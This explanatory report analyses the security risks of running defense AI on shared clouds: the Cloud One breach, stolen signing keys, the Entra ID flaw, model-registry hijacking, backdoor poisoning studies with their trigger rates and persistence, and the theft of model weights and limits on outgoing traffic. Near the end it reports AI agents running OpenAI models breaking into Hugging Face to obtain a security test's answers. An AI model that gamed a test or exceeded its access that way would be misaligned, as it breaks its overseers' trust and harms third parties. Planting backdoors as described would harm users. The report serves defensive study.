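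How long the hackers went unnoticed is uncertain. Two of Reuters' sources said that workers upgrading the system had discovered the intrusion "within the past month or so". The Associated Press, in a story KSL published as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system but critical parts not impacted*, quoted a person who said the hackers had got in early in 2026. If both accounts are right, about seven to ten months passed before anyone noticed. Inquisitr's *Hackers breach Air Force's Cloud One, sources tell Reuters* (2026), a summary produced with AI tools, says the trade outlet Federal News Network reported that contractors had found the breach earlier in the year during maintenance, which would make the delay shorter. None of the accounts establishes that the hackers were active throughout.

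The most reassuring account of the damage comes from an anonymous source, who told the Associated Press that the breach was a minor nuisance, that it had not affected any classified or mission-critical system, and that the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat. No official has said this about Cloud One on the record. The Air Force would not discuss the breach. Gulf News' *Pentagon refuses to confirm reported hack of Air Force cloud system* reported that the Pentagon described its systems as safe and secure but refused to comment on the status of its networks. Inquisitr relayed an NBC News report, based on an unnamed US official, that the attack could have exposed sensitive military information.

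These accounts are partly compatible, because unclassified data can be sensitive. But what followed was more than a "minor nuisance". According to The Straits Times, the Air Force stopped moving back-office applications onto the platform and removed some users' administrator rights. It also blocked updates to existing applications, so staff could not install security fixes just as software companies were disclosing new serious flaws. Investigators called in Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to assess the damage, and two White House councils are looking into the incident. The disruption is the only harm established so far, and some of it came from the Air Force's response rather than directly from the hackers.

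It is also unclear which contractor was responsible, because accounts differ on when Leidos took over the platform from SAIC. A Leidos spokesperson said the company did so in May 2026 under a $454.9 million contract, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). By that account, hackers who entered early in 2026 got in while SAIC was in charge, and the breach was discovered after Leidos took over. Reuters dated the handover to 2025, which would put Leidos in charge the whole time. Responsibility for the breach matters beyond Cloud One because Leidos is also preparing CoreWeave's GPU platform for classified work.

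Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer until 2021, told DefenseScoop that defenders should detect such an intrusion in minutes. Since leaving, he has criticized the service for not keeping up the continuous monitoring he had required. He is partly defending his own program, but a delay of months would support his criticism. In 2023 Cloud One's leaders had claimed a "100% success rate" against attempts to break in, though such a rate can include only the attempts that defenders notice.

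The reports contain no evidence that the hackers moved from Cloud One into the systems that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle use to run their clouds for other customers. Microsoft declined to comment to DefenseScoop, and the other three did not reply before publication. So far, this looks like a failure among military tenants that did not spread to civilian ones. Spreading applications across four companies' clouds should limit the damage if one company fails, but a management layer that spans all four gives an intruder a single place to attack.

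### Stolen keys and forged identities

When a user signs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, a digital pass that other services accept in place of a password. The system signs each token with a secret key to show that it is genuine. Anyone who has the key can make tokens for other users, and services will accept them without requiring a password or a second proof of identity.

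In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organizations and in the accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts set up by the Department of Homeland Security, published these findings in April 2024.

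Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as personal email. A flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens signed with that key also open the mailboxes of companies and government agencies. Microsoft should have retired the key before the attack, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage in 2021 and had no automatic system to replace them. A mistake in a consumer service exposed government email, even though the agencies shared no machine with an attacker and had done nothing wrong.

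The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023, about a month after it began. The department had paid for a tier of Microsoft's service with detailed logs that cheaper plans lacked, and its staff had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft later made the logs available to more customers at no extra charge.

The board called the intrusion preventable and judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It pointed out that other cloud providers had safeguards Microsoft lacked. Microsoft could not tell the board how or when the hackers got the key. In September 2023 the company had suggested that the key leaked through a file saved after a software crash. It later acknowledged that it had found no such file containing the key, but it did not correct its public explanation until March 2024.

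A later flaw in Entra ID, the system that controls access to Microsoft's cloud and office software, could have done far more damage. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could use his own test account to act as any user in other organizations, including their most powerful administrators. This was possible because an old interface did not properly check which organization a certain type of internal token came from. Microsoft gave the flaw, CVE-2025-55241, the maximum severity score of 10.0.

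Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft fixed it within three days. Microsoft found no sign in its records that anyone had abused it. Customers could do little to check this themselves, because their own logs would have shown an intruder's changes to an account but not the reading of data.

The flaw may also have affected government clouds, but this is less certain. Mollema wrote in *One Token to rule them all* that he could not test Microsoft's national clouds, the separate versions it runs for the US government and some other customers, because he had no access to them. He thought an attack from the public cloud was unlikely to work there because national clouds have their own signing keys. He thought one tenant of a national cloud could probably have attacked another in the same cloud, but he called this speculation.

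If he is right, Microsoft's separate identity system for government would have protected DoD users from anyone who opened a commercial account, but not from a compromised contractor or state agency inside the government cloud. The DoD's separation rules for IL5 hardware have much the same limit. The separate identity system also didn't cover some civilian agencies, which use versions of Microsoft's services that rely on the commercial identity system.

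Credentials sent by email can also let hackers who breach one organization enter another's systems. In a separate intrusion that began in late 2023, Russian government hackers broke into Microsoft's corporate email. They used credentials found in the messages to enter a test environment that the Department of Veterans Affairs kept in Microsoft's cloud, according to Fortune (2024). They were inside for one second and apparently did little damage.

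### Engineers in China and the "digital escorts"

A provider's engineers need access to its systems to repair them, and no technical boundary completely protects a tenant from the people who maintain that boundary. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the DoD's cloud systems, which held sensitive but unclassified data, including IL4 and IL5 data.

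DoD rules barred foreign engineers from working on these systems directly, so Microsoft paired them with "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who entered the commands on the engineers' behalf. Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. Some were former military personnel with little programming experience, in jobs that paid little more than minimum wage. One told ProPublica that escorts trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but could not really tell if they did.

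Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that it trained the escorts to protect data, and that it reviewed support requests internally. These are real controls, but the arrangement depended on escorts recognizing harmful commands, which a skilled engineer could disguise as routine repairs. ProPublica did not show that any engineer had done so.

The DoD apparently understood little of this. When ProPublica first asked, a DISA spokesperson could not find anyone who knew of the program. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department in early 2025. The plan mentioned escorted access for staff without the required screening, but not that the staff were foreign or in China, so DISA's assessors could hardly evaluate that risk.

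Three days after the first report, Microsoft announced that it would stop using engineers in China to support the DoD's cloud. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern, ordered an outside audit at Microsoft's expense and opened a separate inquiry into whether the engineers had left anything harmful in the code. In September the DoD barred cloud vendors from using staff in hostile countries on its systems. It also required that escorts be technically qualified for the work they supervise and that vendors keep detailed logs of what foreign engineers do. Congress put the ban into law in December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill.

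The requirement for qualified escorts may prove more useful than the ban. A ban based on location does not stop an administrator in Virginia from selling access, or a hacker from stealing that administrator's credentials, but a supervisor who understands the commands might catch either. Both measures apply to people who work on the DoD's running systems, so they do much less about a fault that an engineer introduces into commercial software that the provider later installs in its defense cloud.

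### Which failures have caused known harm

There are many publicly known victims of stolen keys and credentials, but no publicly known victims of the cache, timing and Rowhammer attacks that researchers have demonstrated on GPUs. Some cases went further beyond demonstration than others.

| Case | Who is known to have exploited it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA toolkit flaws | Researchers only | None |
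| SAP AI Core | Researchers only | None |
| VMware flaws | Attackers, according to Broadcom | Victims not named at the time |
| Cloud One | Unidentified hackers | Disruption, including blocked updates; data loss unknown |
| Microsoft signing key | Hackers linked to China | Email stolen from 22 organizations |
| Entra ID flaw | Researcher only | None that Microsoft found |
| Digital escorts | Nobody known | None shown by ProPublica |
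| GPU side channels and Rowhammer | Researchers only | None |

Some of this difference arises because some attacks are easier to detect than others. The State Department caught the 2023 intrusion because reading a mailbox left a record, whereas timing a shared cache usually leaves none. Rowhammer is easier to notice than cache timing because failed attempts tend to crash programs or produce memory errors.

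The attacks also yield very different amounts of information. A GPU side channel shows roughly what one neighbor is doing, and only after the attacker has found that neighbor and secured a place beside it. Hackers with the stolen Microsoft key could read full messages in chosen mailboxes on several continents. An intelligence service that could do either would normally start with the key. It would have more reason to try the hardware attack if the tenant's provider guarded its keys and control plane well, or if the service only needed to know when a unit was busy.

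This affects what a defense office with a limited budget should pay for first. Dedicated servers would have blocked a neighbor who exploited the NVIDIA toolkit flaws, but they would not have prevented the theft of the signing key. That theft ended after a month because staff read detailed logs.

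## Poisoning through shared models, data and software

Poisoning means altering data, models or software so that a model trained on or built from them behaves wrongly. To poison another tenant's model, an attacker must be able to write to something the victim reads, so running on the same hardware is not enough. Rowhammer is a partial exception because it can flip bits in a neighbor's weights. Most other routes don't depend on shared hardware.

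The table lists what AI customers commonly share and who can change it.

| Shared item | Who can normally write to it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights, from which customers build their own models | The developer and, indirectly, anyone whose text the developer trains on | Everyone who uses or adapts the model |
| Model registry or catalog | The account that owns each model's name, and the company that runs the catalog | Customers who download or deploy the models |
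| Container images, the stored files from which containers start | The publisher of the image and the provider's build system | Everyone who runs the image |
| Datasets | The publisher, its contractors and, for web data, anyone who can post or edit a page | Developers who train on them |
| Fine-tuning service | Each customer, for their own copy of a model | Normally only that customer |
| Prompt cache | The serving software, based on the prompts customers send | Requests that begin with the same text |

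The last two routes, fine-tuning services and prompt caches, are the weakest. A single change through any of the other four can reach many customers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, so a customer who uploads bad data normally damages only their own copy, unless the provider also trains a shared model on that data. In a prompt cache, a customer who sends different text creates a separate entry, so corrupting someone else's entry requires a fault such as a flipped bit.

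### Cases in which researchers gained write access

Some companies let customers upload their own models and run them on shared machines. This is risky because some model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. In 2024 Wiz reported that its researchers had uploaded a model containing such code to Hugging Face and gained enough access to reach other customers' models. Hugging Face scanned uploads and labeled the dangerous ones, but still ran them because many developers used that file format.

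A second weakness at Hugging Face came closer to poisoning. The company also hosts AI applications that customers build, and it kept their container images in an internal registry. Wiz found that many customers shared this registry and that its researchers could download or overwrite every image on it, so an attacker could have replaced a customer's application with an altered version. The two companies worked together on fixes, and Wiz did not report any abuse by others. Hugging Face later adopted Wiz's scanning product, so Wiz is not a disinterested judge of the repairs.

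At Replicate, Wiz found a shared queue that carried customers' prompts to the models and the answers back. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, an attacker could have read every customer's prompts and results. Wiz also showed, by targeting another of its own accounts, that it could change an answer before it reached the customer. The model stayed intact, so this was not strictly poisoning, but a customer who received altered answers would have had trouble telling that the model had not been poisoned.

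Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024 and said no customer data had been compromised. Replicate fully fixed it within 24 hours and encrypted its internal traffic as part of the fix, according to Plushcap's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, which summarizes Replicate's own account.

An attacker can also take over a model's name. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's username and a model name. If an author deletes their account, someone else can register the username and publish a different model under the same name. Programs that request the model by name alone then receive the new one.

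In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found models with abandoned names in the catalogs of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for building and deploying AI. Google's catalog still marked such models as verified for deployment. For each catalog, the researchers registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing their own code, which ran when the service deployed the model. At Google the code gave them access to a container with limited reach, and at Microsoft it gave them a foothold in the user's cloud environment. They also found abandoned names on Kaggle, Google's data science platform, and in thousands of open-source projects.

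Google now scans its catalog every day and blocks models whose authors have disappeared. Unit 42 described no similar change at Microsoft and considered the underlying problem unsolved. It reported no real attacks and described no tests of the catalogs in government clouds. The DoD's rule on physical separation would not, by itself, protect a defense customer from a swapped model, because the file would arrive as a normal download.

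### How little poison a model needs

An attacker who cannot write to a registry can still try to tamper with a model through its training data. Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, ordinary tests can miss the backdoor.

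The number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

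At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest one, but the extra data did not protect it. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

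Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach a model. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior, in which the backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on partly poisoned data and also put them through the later training, using only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

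The backdoor survived, and it worked better in larger models. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear naturally on the target's machines, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. The rate was 10.5 percent with a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model.

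These results required far more than 250 poisoned documents: about 500,000, or 0.1 percent of the training text. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, but they tried this in a single training run and only with the rare string. The results therefore do not show that 250 documents are enough to take over an AI agent. An intelligence service may still be able to plant half a million documents, although doing so unnoticed would be a large operation. The researchers expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they have not tested any.

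Inspecting a dataset before using it may not reveal the danger either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers containing no German words. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, still answered in English after fine-tuning on those lists alone. After fine-tuning on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned a particular name, and never when the name was absent.

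The effect was weaker for a harmful trait. The poison in that experiment was a set of examples of an assistant gaming the way its work was graded. With the trigger present, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile after training on the poison alone, and 15.7 percent after training on a mostly clean mixture. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples help the model learn how the poisoned ones differ.

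Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models, on poisoned data they had prepared themselves, and did not test pretraining. Even so, the finding should worry an organization that buys training data from several contractors. If it tests each delivery separately, it could approve a dataset that becomes harmful only when combined with the others. It would also need to test the model trained on the final mixture.

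It is hard to tell how often anyone poisons models outside the laboratory. Security agencies from eight countries, including the NSA, wrote in joint guidance (NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*) that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but they named no attacker, victim or model. They gave more detail about conventional tampering. In 2024, for example, someone compromised a published AI software library, and users who installed it also unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. For now, malicious code in AI software and model files is better documented than backdoors learned from training data.

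### From a civilian model to a defense model

Because GenAI.mil runs modified versions of public models, a backdoor in the base weights could reach both civilian and military users, even if they use separate facilities. The NSA and its partners warn in *AI Data Security* (2025) that bad training data can compromise both the model trained on it and any model built on that model.

A defense office can weaken a model's backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own clean data, but this may not remove it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this with three coding models of 3 to 30 billion weights. Fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to between 7 and 20 percent. A further stage of training, which rewarded the models for solving programming tasks, left those rates almost unchanged. A backdoor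 that works one time in ten is still dangerous in an agent that handles thousands of tasks.

One advantage of sharing a model with the public is that millions of civilian users are more likely to notice a fault than a small military team. But this helps mainly with faults that anyone can run into. If a fault's trigger appears only in one organization's files, civilian users may never see the bad behavior. A model built only for defense would still be exposed to both kinds of fault if its developer pretrained it on the same public web text.

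### From defense users to a civilian model

Training a civilian model on defense users' prompts or a defense model's outputs also creates risks, most obviously a leak of defense data. Models can memorize parts of their training data, and NCSC-NZ lists attacks that extract memorized text or reveal whether a particular document was in the data. An unclassified logistics request could in principle appear in the civilian model's answer to an unrelated user. NSA data security guidance recommends that organizations generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input, a standard that a public model trained on restricted defense data could not meet.

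A defense model's behavior could also spread through distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's answers. In the German experiment, number lists passed on a habit that no reader could have found in them. Earlier research found that such hidden transfer requires both models to start from the same base, which is likely when a provider sells civilian and defense versions of one product. If the provider had tuned the defense version to answer questions that the public version refuses, a public version trained on its output might start answering some of them too.

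Clarke and colleagues also suggest that a developer who distills several specialized models into one could pass on an unwanted trait that appears only in one model's subject area, so tests on other subjects would miss it. They did not test this, and nobody is known to have found a military trait in a civilian model. OpenAI's stated policy of not training its other models on GenAI.mil data should block this route if it covers the models' answers as well as the users' prompts.

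### What signatures and separate registries can catch

Much of the official advice on poisoning is about checking where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. A digital signature lets a customer confirm who released a file and that it hasn't changed since. In May 2025 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from three allied governments advised organizations to sign each dataset and have whoever revises it sign the new version. They also recommended recording every change in a signed log that nobody can alter undetected. The intended readers include defense contractors and the owners of national security systems.

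The joint guidance that NCSC-NZ published on March 6, 2026 covers models in more detail. The agencies advise organizations to keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved. They also recommend file formats that cannot run code and an "AI bill of materials" that lists a model's components and training data sources. They identify resources shared with other tenants as a risk, and suggest contracts that restrict a provider's use of customer data for training and give customers the right to audit. Both documents give non-binding advice.

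These measures would have helped in most of the known cases. A model uploaded under an abandoned name to replace the original would not carry the original author's signature. Unit 42 advises developers to request an exact version of a model rather than just its name, and to keep their own copies of sensitive models after scanning them. A signature check could also have exposed an overwritten container image at Hugging Face, and a file format that contains no code would have stopped the malicious model upload. None of this would have protected Replicate's customers, because an attacker could have changed a model's answers after it produced them.

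A signature cannot show that a model was sound when its developer released it. The agencies acknowledge in the NCSC-NZ guidance that verification "does not include any modifications made to the data prior to publishing." A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would still sign the resulting model, and a private registry would preserve any backdoor in it. The NSA and its partners want developers of base models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. This request is reasonable, but the certification would cover only compromised data the developer has found.

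The agencies recommend regular performance tests, but these can miss poisoning. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues built did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. The NCSC-NZ guidance also suggests training several models on different data and investigating when their answers disagree. This could expose a backdoor in one of them, but it would work less well for models built on the same base, since they could all have inherited the same backdoor.

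For AI agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the agent can do. The operator can run it in an isolated environment with few permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. These controls limit the damage even if nobody finds the poison. They offer much less protection when the model only gives advice, because a planner can act on a wrong answer about fuel or transport without the model issuing any command that could be blocked.

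## Theft of model weights from shared clusters

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model anywhere, without the refusals and monitoring that its developer built around it, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The thief also avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

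### Where the weights are readable

Developers usually encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but ordinary accelerators cannot compute on encrypted data. Each time a model starts, software on the host fetches the weights, decrypts them and copies them into accelerator memory. They stay readable there while the model runs, unless the provider uses confidential computing.

| Stage | Where the weights are | Who could read them |
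|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted files, including checkpoints and backups | Anyone with access to both the file and its key |
| Loading | The host's main memory, decrypted | Anyone who controls the host |
| Use | Accelerator memory, decrypted | Anyone who controls the host, or a neighbor who breaks through the isolation |

A neighboring tenant never has permission to read the weights. To steal them, the tenant must exploit a flaw, for example through a container escape or, on some workstation cards, a Rowhammer attack that gives access to all of the GPU's memory. Someone who already controls the host needs no further flaw. A cloud administrator may not even need control of the host, because they can use the control plane to copy disks and grant access to keys. An insider at the developer may already have permission to open the weights file.

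In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI developers sometimes still keep weights outside the cluster on researchers' own hardware (including laptops), but expected this to become less common.

Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole weights file, so RAND recommends software that lets staff run or test a model without being able to copy it. The experts it interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a large reduction unnecessary or impractical. The software makes this dispute less important, because a researcher who can only send requests to a model is much less dangerous than one who can download it.

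### How long it takes to move a model

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. A model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so the speed of the connection largely determines whether a theft is practical.

| Route | Bits per second | Time to move 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Covert channel between two partitions of a GPU | 8,500 | About 4 years |
| Network link with a 1-megabit cap on outgoing traffic | 1 million | About 13 days |
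| Ordinary 10-gigabit network link from a compromised host | 10 billion | About 2 minutes |

The first row uses the speed that Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured on the GH200 and assumes that the attacker has already planted a program inside the victim's workload to read the weights and send them. Their faster version would still take a little over two years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete, and about one bit in twenty would arrive wrong.

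Someone who controls the host could finish copying the weights before an administrator had read the first alert. For large models, the practical danger is therefore access to the host or to an administrator's account, and a defense tenant should spend money on securing those before it spends on defenses against side channels.

Limiting outgoing traffic can lengthen the time needed to copy a model's weights from two minutes to 13 days. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced preliminary "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the model's weights. The security systems can block a transfer if they detect unusual traffic. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had broken through most of its other defenses would still have great difficulty copying the weights undetected.

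The 2024 essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* explored a stricter version, a cap on the total data that a model's servers may ever send. This could work because text takes up far less data than weights. One megabit per second is enough for about 125,000 characters of plain English every second. A model that produces images or video would need a much higher limit.

A limit on transfer speed only delays a theft, so someone still has to find the intruder before the transfer finishes. The State Department took about a month to notice the theft of its email in 2023, and the intruders in Cloud One may have gone unnoticed for longer. In either case, a 1-megabit-per-second cap would not have prevented the theft of a 140-gigabyte model, which would take about 13 days to send. The cap would have been more useful for a terabyte of weights, which would take about three months.

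The cap must apply to the combined outbound traffic of all the machines that hold the model. If 1,000 machines were each allowed 1 megabit per second, together they could send 140 gigabytes in under 20 minutes. An intruder who controls the software that enforces the cap can raise it, which is a good reason to enforce it in separate hardware.

RAND found "heated debate" among its experts about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail and severely disrupt legitimate work. The supporters have the better case for a service that sends only text, because its normal traffic is so small. The critics have a stronger case on research clusters, where staff regularly move datasets and checkpoints between sites. In a shared cluster, a provider can't impose one tight limit on every tenant, because some may need to send video. It has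 to apply the limit to the machines that hold the weights and make sure the weights can't reach a tenant with a looser limit.

### What a thief can get without the weights

The timing attacks on shared GPUs have mostly revealed a model's architecture, and only when the attacker could match the victim's activity to a model they had already recorded. Nazaraliyev and colleagues call this "architecture fingerprinting". No attacker in these experiments reconstructed an unknown design or recovered weights.

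Timing reveals a model's design more readily than its weights because the number and size of the layers determine how much work the chip does and in what order. Changing a weight from 0.3 to 0.4, by contrast, usually doesn't affect how long the calculation takes.

An architecture is also worth less to a thief than the weights, because a rival with only the architecture would still have to pay for the training. It is easier to obtain by other means, too. RAND points out that many engineers need to know the architecture and that one of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere.

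Better extraction methods may appear. RAND lists side channels and model extraction among the ways to steal weights. Its experts disagreed sharply about side channels but agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was highly uncertain. For systems that must resist the strongest attackers, RAND recommends making every response take the same amount of time, so that attackers learn nothing from its timing.

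Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without touching its weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that six AI companies based in China had used large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Limits on outgoing traffic do little to prevent this, because the attacker trains a model on answers that the service is supposed to send. The attacker needs an account, which is easy to get for a public model but hard for one on a classified network.

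Criminals who only want to use a model can steal a customer's credentials instead of the weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day from such thefts. A foreign intelligence service has more reason to want the weights, since it can then use the model without anyone watching or cutting off its access.

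### RAND's security levels

AI companies and security researchers now discuss weight theft using a framework that RAND introduced in a 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker that a system could probably stop.

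| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights; software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Output limits enforced in hardware; confidential computing |
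| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information |

RAND's security levels (SLs) are expert judgments that it did not test by attacking real systems. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

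Approval for the DoD's Impact Level 5 (IL5) is weak evidence that a cloud would protect a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service. Impact Levels are based on how sensitive the data is, while RAND's security levels are based on how strong an attacker the system can resist. RAND's SL4 requires compliance with FedRAMP High, which is also the usual starting point for IL5, so an IL5 cloud meets that requirement but may lack others, such as hardware limits on output. It might not even reach SL3, which calls for dedicated devices for weights, because IL5 lets federal tenants share servers.

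IL6 is closer to what the highest level requires. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a list of safeguards for AI development, starts from IL6 but changes some of the selections and adds new controls, so an IL6 authorization alone would not meet that version of SL5.

### Work on the higher levels

Several groups are trying to make SL5 practical for companies to build. The SL5 Task Force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force has written a first SL5 standard and is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading laboratories, according to a staff profile from MATS, an AI safety research program. The task force wants laboratories to be able to protect their core work at this level by 2028. A company that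 waits until it needs SL5 will probably start too late, because secure buildings and hardware take years to plan.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the government advance this work through a national effort to reach that level. RAND has also extended its framework to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across documents, code, conversations and people's memories. A cap on outgoing traffic, for example, would not stop an engineer from explaining a training method to a competitor.

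### What Anthropic has promised

A company's current security plans may be far below RAND's upper levels, as Anthropic's commitments show. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic adopted a standard called ASL-3, which is meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. The standard includes more than 100 security controls, one of which requires two people to authorize access to the weights.

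Shortly before that release, on May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The revised standard therefore did not cover attacks through an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic had promised protection from corporate espionage teams. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that these included any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose machines hold Claude's weights, and that Anthropic was unlikely to be able to stop them. This problem matters more for shared clusters. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, responded with a note on the post.

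Whether the company broke its promise depends on how one reads the policy. But the essay is right that a cloud provider's staff could in principle reach any weights its hosts can read, because the provider controls those hosts. The essay does not show that anyone at the three companies has tried to do this. Contracts, internal controls and the likely damage to their business would discourage the companies, but an administrator could still act alone or lose a password.

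In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and stopped promising to carry out its strictest measures regardless of what other companies did. The July 2026 version recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 once AI can replace or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, but Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that some of its former commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind.

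That argument partly holds for the world as a whole, because a spy who wants a powerful model can steal it from whichever laboratory is easiest to break into. It is less reassuring to a defense customer whose plans depend on one particular model staying secret, because a rival laboratory's weak security does not reduce the harm from losing that model.

Anthropic has publicly set a goal of greatly strengthening its defenses against weight theft and interference with training by July 1, 2027. It has also built a prototype for running its main work under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the outside. In May 2026 it doubted that such isolation was feasible within one to two years. By October it had tested working environments and planned to run some models in isolated ones "in the near future". The prototype is an early step toward SL5 because it focused on lost productivity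 and did not include physical security to the same standard.

### Reported thefts

The closest known case to weight theft in 2025 or 2026 was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026, it disclosed that intruders had used internal Fireworks credentials to enter customers' accounts. The breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Incomplete models" could mean models still in training. Fireworks has not said whether the intruders took enough of any model to run it.

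In a second breach, on October 23, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. Greig reported that the next day they used their access to the provider to run their own program on those machines. The intruders accessed datasets and other AI-related data, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files.

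In both breaches, the intruders used credentials and access to machines, which is consistent with the transfer times. No report mentions a GPU side channel. The second breach also shows that a model company's customers depend on cloud providers they may never have heard of.

In July 2026, AI agents running OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which stores model weights, and gained access to internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. The agents were looking for answers to a security test, according to Fortune (2026). They apparently weren't trying to steal a model, but a spy with the same access might have tried.

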